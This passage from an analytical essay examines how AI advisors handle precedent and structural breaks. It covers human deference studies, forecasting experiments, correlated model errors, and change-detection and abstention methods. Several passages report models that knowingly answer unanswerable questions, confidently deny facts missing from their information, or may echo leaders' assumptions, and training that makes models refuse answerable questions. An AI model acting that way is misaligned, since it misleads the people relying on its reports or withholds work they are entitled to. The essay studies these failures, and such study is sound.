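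Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately chose an AI that would fail, and stronger models got many of the same questions right. The experiments therefore measure how people respond to bad advice, not how often they will get it. Diplomats with careers at stake may also be more careful than people answering film trivia for ten cents.

Evidence is mixed on whether expertise protects people. More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI in the tumour study. But The Transmitter describes a test of 50 mammogram readers in which the six most skilled became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used an automated aid.

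Some professionals hardly defer at all. A researcher interviewed 23 criminal judges and other court officials in one US state and found that judges routinely ignored a tool that scored defendants' risk of reoffending, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Some officials didn't know their courts were supposed to use it. A score on a form is probably easier to ignore than an agent that writes the analysis and argues for it.

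### Forecasts made with a chatbot

Two experiments tested whether AI advice improves people's forecasts, and they point in opposite directions.

*Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) describes an experiment with about 300 managers and executives. Each saw a recent chart of Nvidia's share price and privately forecast the price a month ahead. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to discuss the stock in small groups or to consult ChatGPT without talking to anyone, and asked for a second forecast.

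*AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that executives who used ChatGPT raised their price forecasts by $5.11 on average, while those who talked to peers lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT users' second forecasts proved less accurate than their first, while the peer groups' second forecasts proved more accurate. ChatGPT users also became more likely to give prices with decimals, which the researchers took as a sign of overconfidence.

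The researchers suggest, as one explanation, that ChatGPT had learned from a record in which Nvidia kept rising, and so encouraged managers to expect the rise to continue. This is plausible, and it would mean that precedent misled the managers through a recent trend rather than a long-run average. But the experiment covered only one share over one month. If Nvidia had jumped that month, the same optimism would have looked like skill, even with more managers in the study.

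The design also changed two things at once, because ChatGPT users could not talk to colleagues. No group simply thought again without ChatGPT or discussion, so some of the gap may come from the benefits of discussion. The ChatGPT version had no live market data, which most AI advisors can now look up.

The larger trial, reported in *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024), is more favourable to AI. In November 2023, the researchers asked 991 people to forecast six quantities for the end of the year, including a share index and the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea. One group had an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo and instructed to reason like a superforecaster, starting from base rates. A second group had an assistant built on the same model but instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. A control group had an older, weaker model that gave no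 forecasts.

| Group | Average error | Average error without the Bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecaster assistant | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Overconfident assistant | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Weak model, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 |

Both assistants had better (lower) scores than the control, and the one that neglected base rates did about as well as the other. A difference between the two appeared only after the researchers dropped a question about Bitcoin's computing power, which many people seem to have confused with its price. The researchers had not planned to drop the question.

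People evidently didn't copy their assistants' answers. When asked directly, the overconfident assistant overestimated the number of migrants by 471 percent, yet people who used it did about as well on that question as the control group. The conversation may have helped by making them think in numbers.

Since the control group also had an AI, the trial can't show whether people would have done better or worse without one. The questions closed within six weeks, and the trial wasn't designed to test structural breaks. It is still better evidence about ordinary forecasting than the Nvidia experiment, because it covers six quantities instead of one.

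### What is easiest to defend

John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1936 that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally". He was writing about investors, but the same often seems true in organizations. An official who relied on the 2 percent could point to the record if the neighbour's government fell, while one who paid for an unused evacuation plan might find it harder to explain why this case had seemed different.

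The best evidence that automated advice shields people from blame comes from bail decisions in Kentucky. Judges there had long seen a computed risk score for each defendant. In June 2011 they also began to receive recommendations, but only for defendants whose scores fell below a cut-off, according to *Algorithmic Help* (2023) in the newsletter Plausibly Exogenous. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used this change to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the score. It found that recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases.

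The judges already had the scores, so better prediction doesn't explain the change. Albright's results are consistent with the idea that a recommendation makes a mistake less damaging to the judge, who can share the blame for it. This protection isn't always harmful, since most of the bail judges that Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

The Kentucky study concerns a simple statistical tool and a routine decision. The tool's recommendation made judges more willing to risk releasing someone who would commit a crime, which is the dangerous mistake for a judge, so the study doesn't show that precedent is safer than novelty. An AI advisor that recommended an evacuation plan might similarly make a nervous official more willing to adopt it.

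Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation. People thought the doctor's decision more reasonable if it followed the AI's advice, and also if the doctor provided the standard treatment. When the AI recommended the standard treatment and the doctor chose a different one, the decision therefore seemed less reasonable on both grounds.

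If officials expect similar judgments, departing from the usual course is especially risky when an advisor has recommended that course. The study used imaginary cases in a survey, but it concerns AI, unlike Keynes's remark.

### When a decision becomes a precedent

Organizations keep records of what they decided and why, and an AI advisor may search those records before advising on a later decision. If an old decision followed the AI's advice and the AI treats it as fresh evidence, the AI can end up using its own earlier advice as support.

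Suppose the ministry's files contain three memos describing the risk of a collapse as low, and the advisor halves the odds of a collapse for each memo. Its estimate falls from 30 percent to about 5 percent. But if the second and third memos repeated the first, and the first relied on the advisor, the three memos amount to at most one piece of evidence. Halving the odds once gives about 18 percent, and even that is too low if the first memo only repeated what the advisor had said.

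A decision can also determine what the organization observes. A ministry that considers a collapse unlikely may post fewer people to watch the barracks, and then hear less about unrest there. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2018) analyzes a similar process in a mathematical model of simple prediction software. If the software sends police where past records show the most crime, and officers record the crime they find there, the software can keep sending them to the same neighbourhood whatever the true crime rates are. No study seems to track a language model's advice through an institution's files and back into later advice.

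Theories of organizational learning, which were originally about people, explain why such loops might be hard to leave. James March's *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991) distinguishes exploiting what an organization already knows from exploring alternatives. Exploitation brings benefits sooner and more reliably, so organizations tend to neglect exploration even when they need it to survive.

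March illustrated part of the problem by simulating an organization with a set of official beliefs about the world. Members gradually adopted the official beliefs, which in turn shifted toward those of the more accurate members. When members adopted the official beliefs quickly, the organization ended up knowing less, because dissenting views disappeared before it could learn from them. When the world kept changing and nobody left or joined, everyone eventually shared the same outdated beliefs and had no way to correct them. Moderate turnover helped, because newcomers brought in different beliefs.

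If everyone consults the same AI advisor, the effect could be similar to everyone adopting the official view very quickly. The 86 percent agreement in Anthropic's trial makes this more plausible, though the trial had only one round and the damage in March's model takes many rounds to appear.

Daniel Levinthal and March described the bias more fully in *The Myopia of Learning* (1993). Organizations learn most from what is close in time and place, and from successes more than failures. They therefore get better at what they already do and may miss more distant threats. Levinthal and March also described the opposite trap, in which an organization drops each new idea after its first failure and never gets good at anything. A ministry that adopted a new theory of its neighbour after every surprise would be in that trap.

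Natarajan Balasubramanian, Yang Ye and Mingtao Xu applied these ideas to AI in *Substituting Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2022). They argue that when machine learning replaces people's decisions, an organization uses fewer methods and understands less about why they work. If conditions then changed, it would have fewer alternatives to try and know less about how to choose among them. A ministry whose analysts had stopped studying the neighbour's army would face this problem as soon as the advisor failed.

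Their argument is theoretical, and it is strongest where AI replaces people instead of advising them. AI might also make exploration faster. An analyst can ask for ten ways a government could fall and get them in a minute, and an AI advisor that regularly offered such lists could broaden what the ministry considers.

### The same advice for everyone

Angelo Romasanta, Llewellyn Thomas and Natalia Levina tested whether language models adapt strategic advice to the company that asks for it. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* that the researchers ran seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, through 15,000 simulations. Each simulation posed a choice between two strategies, such as long-term or short-term growth, or using technology to replace or support workers.

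The models usually favoured the same options whatever the company's circumstances. Rewording the question or asking for pros and cons often made little difference. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, Levina describes the favoured strategies as management buzzwords and trends. The researchers attribute the pattern to training text, in which words like "augmentation" sound progressive and words like "commoditization" sound outdated.

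This is a slightly different problem from relying on precedent. The models' advice seems to reflect what is currently popular in business writing more than the long record of what has worked.

Uniform advice can also be right. If 80 percent of companies do better with a long-term strategy, recommending it to all companies is right 80 percent of the time. An advisor that recommended it to a random 80 percent and the alternative to the rest would look more responsive but be right only 68 percent of the time. The study therefore gives strong reason to doubt that the advice is tailored, but weaker reason to think it is bad. It also didn't test what companies do with the models' recommendations.

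Uniformity matters most when the advice is wrong. The World Economic Forum's *How AI is rewriting the decisions that leaders need to make* (2026) argues that organizations using the same models will develop the same blind spots and make the same errors at the same time, leaving whole industries more vulnerable to shocks. It gives no data for this, but the underlying logic is sound.

Ten ministries might each have an advisor with a 20 percent chance of missing a coming collapse. If the advisors' errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.2 to the tenth power, or about 1 in 10 million. If all ten follow the same model, it is 1 in 5. Each ministry's chance of a miss is 20 percent either way, so none of them could detect the risk of all ten failing together by checking its own record.

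Most real cases lie between these extremes. If each of n advisors has errors with variance v, and the correlation between any two advisors' errors is c, then

variance of the average error = v × (c + (1 − c) / n)

Asking more advisors helps much less when they tend to make the same errors. If each advisor's error has variance v, averaging the advice of ten independent advisors reduces the variance to 0.1v. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 0.55v, and even a thousand advisors could not bring it below 0.5v.

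Different language models seem to make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. More accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them, so switching suppliers may not make the advice much more independent.

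Other evidence is less worrying. In the pension experiment, two OpenAI models received identical information, and one produced a much riskier portfolio than the other. In the trial of forecasting assistants, Schoenegger and colleagues also checked whether AI made a group's median forecast less accurate, and found no consistent harm. But when they excluded the Bitcoin question, the median forecasts of people with the overconfident assistant had an error of 0.28, compared with 0.15 for the control group, even though those people had individually done better than the control group. One would expect this if the assistant helped each person a little but pushed many of them in the same wrong direction.

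Institutions also made the same mistakes as one another before they had language models. Central banks largely failed to anticipate the inflation of 2021 and 2022, although each had its own staff and models. A fair test would therefore compare AI advisors with human experts who read the same reports and talk to each other, not with perfectly independent ones.

### An advisor that agrees with the leader

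In *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?* (2026), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo raises a different worry, that AI may amplify leaders' biases by "handing them back their own assumptions with the authority of objective analysis". On this view, the main danger is the leader's own beliefs, whether or not they relate to the historical record.

The two worries lead to different predictions. If one minister thinks the neighbour's government is solid and another thinks it is doomed, an advisor that relies too heavily on precedent would tell both that the chance of it falling is 2 percent. An advisor that repeats their assumptions back to them might tell the first 2 percent and the second 40. A ministry could easily check for this by asking the same question several times with a different opinion in each prompt.

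*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) reports a test of this kind. Earlier research had given many teams of social scientists the same data on whether immigration reduces support for social policy, and their own attitudes had influenced their results. When two AI coding agents were instructed to hold an anti-immigration belief, their average estimates barely changed. One agent's moved from −0.008 to −0.007, and the other's moved by the same amount. This counts against Yarhi-Milo's worry, at least for statistical work, though a conversation about a foreign government leaves much more room for flattery than a dataset does.

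In Anthropic's trial, the agent also influenced the expert. But the researchers had assigned the agent its opinions, and an ordinary chatbot that hears the minister's view first may be quicker to agree.

Both worries could also apply to the same advisor. It could give the minister who trusts the neighbour the country's own fifty quiet years as the reference class, and give the minister who doesn't the aged rulers who lost their armies. Each answer would cite real precedents, and neither minister would have reason to suspect that the advisor had chosen them to fit the minister's existing view.

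## Detecting that precedent may not apply

A better advisor would warn both ministers when past cases may no longer apply, instead of picking a precedent to suit each one. Several methods can help detect this, some decades older than language models, but all of them sometimes raise an alarm when nothing important has changed.

### The cost of a false alarm

The title of Reinhart and Rogoff's *This Time Is Different* (2009) is ironic. Carmen Reinhart calls the phrase a universal mantra among people who think crises happen "to someone else at some other time". The book covers financial crises in 66 countries and reports that experts claimed each time that the old rules of valuation no longer applied. These claims were comforting because they gave lenders and investors a reason to ignore earlier crashes.

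The book is strong evidence that such claims can lead to large losses, but weaker evidence of how often they are wrong. A history of crises collects the claims that came before a crash. It tends to leave out correct claims that an economy had become safer, because no crash followed them.

A false alarm can also make people expect too much change. On March 10, 2023, Silicon Valley Bank failed after a run on its deposits. The US Federal Reserve had been raising interest rates for a year. According to Good Judgment, futures traders swung sharply toward betting that the increases were over, while its superforecasters barely changed their forecasts because the Fed had not signaled a stop. The Fed raised rates again on March 22.

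The company gives no figures for its superforecasters in that episode. Like professional forecasters, the crowd on Good Judgment Open, the company's public forecasting site, expected a rise, and its final forecast put the chance at 81 percent.

Traders were also partly right. Kalshi's *Banking chaos scrambles all Fed projections* (2023) reports that the median forecast on its prediction market for the rate after the June meeting fell from 5.50–5.75 percent to 5.00–5.25 percent, and the forecast for May fell from 5.25–5.50 percent to the same range. Both lower forecasts proved right. The bank's failure may well have changed the path of interest rates, but by less than the most alarmed traders thought.

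Later comparisons make it less likely that the superforecasters were simply lucky. Karvetski's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* compared them with Polymarket on 25 meetings of four central banks. Their average Brier score was 0.102, better than the market's 0.126. Karvetski works for Good Judgment, and central banks usually do roughly what people expect, so this is modest evidence about whether superforecasters can recognize a real break from precedent.

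### When 30 percent is enough

Suppose 5 percent of the situations an advisor meets are real breaks. A detector as accurate as the invented conflict model described earlier would catch 80 percent of them and raise a false alarm in 10 percent of the other situations. In 1,000 situations, it would catch 40 of the 50 breaks and raise 95 false alarms. Only 40 of its 135 alarms, or about 30 percent, would be correct.

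As with outbreaks of conflict, the result depends heavily on how common breaks are:

| Share of situations that are breaks | Share of alarms that are correct | Chance of a break when there is no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 30% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 67% | 5.3% |

The first column is itself a base rate, and analysts can disagree about its reference class as they do about any other.

An alarm that is wrong 70 percent of the time may still be worth acting on. Let p be the probability of a break, F the cost of a false alarm (preparing for nothing), and M the cost of a miss (the extra loss from being unprepared). Preparing wastes F if there is no break, an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × M. Preparing is therefore cheaper when

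p > F / (F + M)

If an unneeded evacuation plan costs the foreign ministry €2 million and not having a needed one costs €18 million, the threshold is 2 / 20, or 10 percent. A 30 percent chance exceeds that, so the ministry should pay for the plan. If abandoning a sound gas contract costs €60 million and keeping a bad one costs €40 million, the threshold is 60 percent, so the same 30 percent chance is not enough to justify abandoning the contract.

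The ministry would also have to put a value on lives, which people will dispute. And F can grow with repetition, because staff who have seen mostly false alarms may ignore the next alarm. The rule doesn't settle those matters, but it shows why an advisor shouldn't have one fixed level of alarm for every decision.

### Adding up small surprises

The cumulative-sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, looks for a change in a series of numbers. One month with many protests proves little, but a run of high months may. The test keeps a running total of the evidence and updates it after each observation x:

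S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + log[new(x) / old(x)])

old(x) is the probability of the observation under the old process, and new(x) is its probability under the process the analyst suspects has replaced it. For continuous quantities, these are probability densities. Observations that fit the new process better raise the total, and the others lower it. The total can't go below zero, so a long period without change can't push it so low that it hides a later change. The test raises an alarm when the total reaches a chosen threshold.

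Suppose the observations follow a bell curve, and the analyst is looking for a rise of one standard deviation in the average. The term added each time is then z − 0.5, where z is how many standard deviations the observation lies above the old average. With an old average of 10 protests a week and a standard deviation of 4, five weeks might look like this:

| Week | Protests | z | Added to the total | Running total |
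|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 16 | 1.5 | +1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 13 | 0.75 | +0.25 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 9 | −0.25 | −0.75 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 18 | 2.0 | +1.5 | 2.0 |

After a real shift of this size, z averages 1, so the total rises by about 0.5 per observation. A common kind of threshold, log 1000 (about 6.9), guarantees an average wait of at least 1,000 observations before a false alarm. Detecting the shift then takes about 6.9 / 0.5, or 14, observations.

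For weekly data, the delay is 14 weeks, with a false alarm less than once in 19 years on average. For monthly data, it is 14 months, which is longer than the year the ministry asked about. Lowering the threshold to log 100 cuts the delay to about 9 observations but guarantees an average of only 100 observations before a false alarm. The test can detect larger shifts sooner. If the average rises by two standard deviations and the analyst has set the test for a shift of that size, the delay is about 4 observations.

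Better mathematics can't remove this delay. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that no rule with as few false alarms has a shorter worst-case delay than this one, provided the analyst has described the old and new processes correctly. That condition is hard to meet. A test set to find a rise in protests would not raise an alarm if they stopped because the police had arrested every organizer, although that might be the more important change. The ministry could run a second test for falls, but it would first have to think of that possibility.

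### Betting on a change

A conformal test martingale doesn't require a description of the new process. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed the method in the early 2000s. It bets imaginary money against the assumption that past and future observations are alike, in four steps:

1. Give each new observation a score for strangeness, such as its distance from the average.
2. Rank that score among all the scores so far. If nothing has changed, the newest observation is equally likely to take any rank.
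3. Bet on the rank. For example, multiply the capital by 1.5 if the observation falls in the stranger half, and by 0.5 if it doesn't.
4. Start with a capital of 1 and raise an alarm if it reaches 100.

As long as past and future are alike, the bet is fair, because the average of 1.5 and 0.5 is 1. Mathematicians call the capital in a fair game a martingale. If it starts at 1 unit, the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1 percent. If that chance were higher, a gambler could stop on reaching 100 and end up with more than 1 unit on average, which is impossible in a fair game.

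So the ministry could run the test for decades with at most a 1 percent chance of ever raising a false alarm. The cumulative-sum test has no such limit and will raise one if it runs long enough. The 1 percent applies to each series, though, so a ministry that monitored 200 countries could expect up to two false alarms on average.

If 90 percent of observations after a break fall in the stranger half, the capital grows by about 34 percent per observation. If it was still 1 at the break, it reaches 100 after about 16 observations. In a quiet period, this simple bet loses about 13 percent of its capital per observation, so after 40 quiet months it would need about 35 observations to reach 100. Practical versions reduce the problem by betting little until the ranks start to look uneven.

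In the strict sense used here, observations are "alike" only if their order carries no information. Protests that rise every summer and inflation that carries over from one year to the next both violate this assumption, even without a structural break. An analyst can instead apply the test to a forecasting model's errors. If the model accounts for seasons and persistence, its errors should come in no particular order until something changes.

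### Unfamiliar text

Researchers have developed other detectors for the text that language models work with. Out-of-distribution detection means identifying inputs unlike those a model was trained on. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes the standard methods. The simplest uses the model's highest output probability, which tends to be lower for unfamiliar inputs. Another uses the Mahalanobis distance to measure how far the model's internal representation of an input is from those of familiar inputs, allowing for how much the familiar ones normally vary in each direction.

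A third method, the energy score, corrects a weakness in the first. Suppose a model gives two possible answers raw scores of 10 and 5. The usual conversion to probabilities (softmax) depends only on the difference between the scores, so the first answer gets 99.3 percent. Raw scores of 2 and −3 also give 99.3 percent, although both answers now have much less support. The energy score keeps that information:

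energy = −log(sum of e^score over all answers)

It is about −10 in the first case and −2 in the second, and a higher energy suggests a less familiar input.

An AI system's confidence alone can fail badly as a warning that precedent may not apply. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) trained a classifier to tell human writing from machine writing and tested it on 10,000 texts from ten subject areas that were not in its training data. For 99.4 percent of the texts, the classifier gave a probability below 5 percent or above 95 percent. It wrongly labelled 60.4 percent of the 5,000 human-written texts as machine-written with at least 95 percent confidence. This result comes from one classifier on one task.

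The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that further training on familiar material can improve a language model's detection of unfamiliar material. But a ministry that rents a commercial model often can't see its raw scores or internal representations. Long documents are also difficult because one sentence about departing troops hardly affects an average over a 2,000-word briefing. *AP-OOD* (2026) uses attention pooling, which can give some words more weight than others.

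A more basic limitation for the ministry is that these methods detect unfamiliar text rather than changes in the world. "Will the government fall within twelve months?" is a very familiar question, and troop withdrawals and late pay are familiar subjects. Nothing in the wording shows that the old relation between protests and coups has ended. The detector might rate a badly translated memo about a routine matter as much more unfamiliar.

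A language model can also check a finished forecast. *The Forecast Critic* (Bhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed models charts of a series and its forecast, with half of the forecasts deliberately spoiled. The best model had an F1 score of 0.88, compared with 0.97 for a human expert. The models were worst at noticing when a forecast left out a rise in sales that they should have expected from past promotions.

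That is useful for catching faulty software. But the prompt included the instruction that a reasonable forecast should generally follow the historical direction. The models might therefore rate a forecast as unreasonable even if it correctly predicted a break from that direction, and a ministry using such a checker could enforce precedent instead of questioning it.

### Whether models decline to answer

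An advisor could also show that it lacks relevant knowledge by declining to answer, which researchers call abstention. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, many of which had no definite answer. One question was how much medicine to give a dog whose weight was not stated.

Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24 percent less, on average, than the versions without it. They often gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models detect internally that a problem can't be solved but don't report it.

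Those models are old now, but the weakness still appears in newer tests. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) gave six models pictures and instructions for a robot. The models declined 41.3 percent of the time when the object named in the instruction was missing, but only 2.6 percent when the instruction could have meant more than one object. More reasoning effort made models in the GPT-5.4 family abstain less often.

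The test closest to the ministry's problem uses facts newer than the record. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models with 300 questions about features added to the game Minecraft after March 2025, but supplied only older documents. A correct response stated that the information was missing. Some models ran both with and without extended reasoning, for 40 configurations in all.

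| What the model could search | Average share of unanswerable questions on which it admitted not knowing |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.1% |
| Older documents, once | 56.4% |
| Older documents, with up to two more searches | 46.4% |

One question was how much protection copper horse armor gives. The answer is 4 points, but the old documents covered only leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor. One model correctly answered that it couldn't tell. Another answered that copper horse armor wasn't a recognized item and would give 0 points. ChatGPT made the same mistake when it denied that Maduro had been captured. Both took a gap in their information to mean that something didn't exist or hadn't happened.

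Further searching made some models less cautious. GPT-OSS 120B first declined to answer a question about a new creature called the Sulfur Cube, but after more searches it found a passage about Magma Cubes and answered from that. On the answerable questions, the extra searches raised average accuracy only from 68.5 to 69.3 percent. Precedent can mislead a political advisor in much the same way, if a long enough search turns up a case with a similar name.

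Thakur and colleagues found no significant relation between a model's abstention and its size or release date. Their results come from one game, and the prompt didn't mention that the game might contain newer items. Mentioning this might have helped.

Developers can train models to abstain more, but the models may then decline questions they could answer. In the Minecraft test, such training raised one small model's correct abstentions from 35.7 to 89.3 percent, but the model then attempted only 43.6 percent of the questions it could have answered.

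Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, got a better trade-off in mathematics. They gave a model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and c for "I don't know", so answering scores higher on average only if the chance of being right is above c. Ordinary training with such a reward can produce a model that always declines, so they changed the training objective to keep pushing the model toward solving the problem. With c at 0.8, errors on the AIME, a hard mathematics competition, fell from 79.1 to 8.9 percent, while right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. By those figures, the model trained this way declined about three quarters of the problems.

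Reasoning that gets stuck is a sign that a mathematics problem is too hard. There may be no such sign with the ministry's question, because an advisor can always reason from the neighbour's uneventful history to an answer of 2 percent without getting stuck. Arora and colleagues could also score every attempt immediately, while few political breaks are available for training.

Nobody knows whether the government will fall, and the advisor can properly express that uncertainty as a probability rather than answering "I don't know". But the ministry needs to find out whether the advisor detects when it has no basis for its probability. *PhantomBench* (2026) found that models' behaviour on invented concepts reliably predicts their behaviour on rare real ones, so the ministry could ask its advisor how a treaty that doesn't exist affects the neighbour's army. An advisor that explains the effect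 in detail probably can't be trusted to report gaps in its knowledge of obscure real treaties.

### The chance of a new kind of crisis

When the danger is an outcome that nobody has listed, the record can still give a rough idea of how often the list fails. The mathematician I. J. Good published the method in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. If N is the number of past cases and n₁ is the number of types seen exactly once, then

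chance that the next case is of a new type ≈ n₁ / N

Suppose the ministry's files describe 300 past crises, and 12 types of crisis appear only once. The estimate is 12 / 300, or 4 percent.

We can remove each crisis from the file in turn and check whether its type appears among the other 299. It does for all but the 12 one-off crises, each of which would have surprised someone who had only the rest of the file. If the next crisis comes from the same process, the chance that it surprises the ministry should be about 12 in 300.

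If each crisis has a 4 percent chance of being a new type, there is about a one in three chance that at least one of the next ten will be. An advisor that assigns all of its probability to the known types is therefore overconfident.

The estimate depends on how finely analysts divide the types. If they count all coups as one type, few types will appear only once. If they separate coups by unpaid armies from coups by presidential guards, more types will appear only once, and the estimate will rise. Neither division is wrong, but each estimate applies only to the list of types used to calculate it.

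The estimate also assumes that new crises arise in the same way as the old ones, which would be false after a structural break. And because it applies to crises in general, the ministry can't use it to predict whether the new type will appear in the neighbour or what that type will be.

### Letting a model propose and a test check

Text and numbers have different weaknesses as warnings, so it makes sense to combine them. *Enhancing Regime Shift Detection Using Unstructured Data* (Yi, Mehra and colleagues, 2026) did this for the US government debt market from 2010 to 2024.

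Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the minutes of each Federal Reserve policy meeting alongside those of the previous one. It classified the change in policy as a major pivot, an incremental step or no change, and the prompt told it to expect at most one major pivot a year. For each pivot it proposed, a statistical test examined 14 daily series, such as bond yields and inflation. The test fitted one model to the 90 days before the date, another to the 90 days after, and a third to the whole period. It then calculated

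LR = 2 × (fit before + fit after − fit of the single model)

where each "fit" is the logarithm of how probable the data are under that model. Two models always fit at least as well as one, so the researchers simulated 500 data sets without a break and accepted a proposed date only if its LR was larger than nearly all of the simulated ones.

A second method worked in the opposite direction, with a statistical detector proposing dates from the numbers and the language model judging whether the minutes on either side could explain a break. The researchers scored all the results against a list of 26 policy shifts. F2 is like F1 but gives more weight to finding every shift than to avoiding false alarms. PCMCI, the detector in the last two rows, looks for changes in which series help predict which others.

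| Method | Shifts found, out of 26 | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model's proposals, checked by the test | 20 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Best detector using numbers alone | 17 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| PCMCI alone | 9 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Both routes, with PCMCI | 23 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The results support reading the text, and a second language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did about as well. They give much less support to the idea that a statistical test can catch a language model's mistakes, because the test rejected none of the model's proposals and so couldn't show which ones were good.

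The scoring was also generous. A detection counted as correct if it came within 90 days of a listed shift, so a date chosen at random from the period would have matched about 60 percent of the time. The detectors that used numbers alone had a precision of 64 to 71 percent, only slightly better than chance. The language model's proposals had a precision of 87 percent and usually gave the exact day.

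Identifying the exact day in hindsight is different from giving a warning on that day. The Fed publishes its minutes three weeks after each meeting, and the test needs 90 days of data after the proposed date. Claude had probably also read many later accounts of these decisions during training.

The list of shifts includes the rate rise of March 22, 2023, after Silicon Valley Bank failed. PCMCI detected this shift, but the language model missed it. The superforecasters did well by assuming that the meeting would continue existing policy. Treating the meeting as a shift or as a continuation is defensible, because the Fed kept raising rates while the relations among market prices changed. A warning that precedent has failed is incomplete unless it specifies which relation has changed, since others may still hold.

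The text-based method depends on someone writing the change down. Central banks announce most of their policy changes, and a patron may announce that it is withdrawing its troops, but officers planning a coup keep their plans secret. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't find shifts that nobody announces.

### Events that leave no trace beforehand

No detector can give useful warning of a first event that leaves no trace in the data beforehand. By Bayes' rule, an alarm multiplies the odds of a break by the share of breaks that set it off, divided by the share of other situations that do. For the detector described above, that factor is 80 / 10, or 8. But if the data before a break look exactly like the data before an ordinary year, the detector will raise an alarm before 10 percent of such breaks, just as it does in 10 percent of ordinary years. The factor is then 1, so the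 probability of a break stays at 5 percent after an alarm.

Making the detector more sensitive doesn't help, because it raises both shares equally. A more capable language model faces the same limit if it has only the same data. The cumulative-sum test and the conformal martingale can detect such a change once new observations arrive, but by then the government may have fallen.

Whether an event leaves a trace depends on which records someone keeps. A patron's secret decision to withdraw may be invisible in the neighbour's protest counts but obvious in the patron's shipping contracts. Collecting different kinds of data will therefore often help the ministry more than building a better detector for the data it has. The ministry already has two traces, the troops' departure and the late pay.

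When an event leaves no trace beforehand, the ministry can only decide in advance whether to prepare without an alarm. The same rule applies, with the base rate as p. At a 5 percent chance of a break, the €2 million evacuation plan isn't worth buying, because its threshold is 10 percent. A simpler plan that cost €500,000 and prevented the same €18 million loss would have a threshold of about 3 percent, so the ministry should buy it now.

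## How an advisor can say that precedent may not apply

An advisor that suspects precedent doesn't apply has to tell the ministry in a way that officials can use. A warning like "The situation is unprecedented, so treat this estimate with caution" fits almost any forecast and doesn't help officials decide on an evacuation plan.

### What a useful warning contains

A useful warning about the neighbour would give the ministry four things:

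1. The past cases behind the number, such as 400 country-years of governments in the region.
2. The conditions under which those cases are a guide. Nearly all of those rulers had an army that would defend them.
3. The condition that now looks doubtful. The soldiers' pay is late, and the foreign troops who could have protected the ruler have left.
4. An observation that would help settle the doubt, such as whether army units obey an order to clear the next large protest.

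Each part can affect the number. In the region's invented record, 6 of the 20 aged rulers who had lost the army fell within a year, compared with 6 falls in the other 380 country-years. The chance of a fall is therefore about 30 percent if this ruler has lost the army and 2 percent if he still has it. An advisor that thinks there is a 40 percent chance he has lost it should answer

0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 30% ≈ 13%

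The 40 percent chance that the ruler has lost the army is the weakest number here, because it is a judgment about one army and no statistics support it. But once the advisor has stated it, an official who knows the generals can replace it with their own estimate. The evacuation plan is worth buying if the chance of a fall is above 10 percent, which it is if the chance that the ruler has lost the army is above about 29 percent.

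Suppose that units would obey the order to clear a protest 90 percent of the time if the army is loyal, and 30 percent of the time if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, a refusal raises the chance that the ruler has lost the army from 40 to 82 percent, and obedience lowers it to 18 percent. The chance of a fall is then 25 percent after a refusal and 7 percent after obedience. The plan's threshold of 10 percent is between those figures, so the observation could change the decision. If both were above 10 percent, the ministry would have no reason to wait for the protest before buying the plan.

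### Probability and confidence

Another advisor might also answer 13 percent because 13 percent of several hundred very similar governments had fallen. If the ministry has to choose today and can't change its mind, the two answers are equally useful. But the next piece of news is likely to change them by different amounts, which matters if the ministry can wait, pay for better information or choose something reversible.

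US intelligence agencies have rules that cover most of what a useful warning that precedent may not apply should include. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive usually known as ICD 203, requires analysts to state separately how likely an event is and how confident they are in the basis for that judgment. Confidence may depend on the logic, the quantity and quality of the sources, and how well the analysts understand the topic. Analysts must also state any assumption their argument depends on, explain what follows if it is wrong and, where appropriate, identify signs that would change the judgment.

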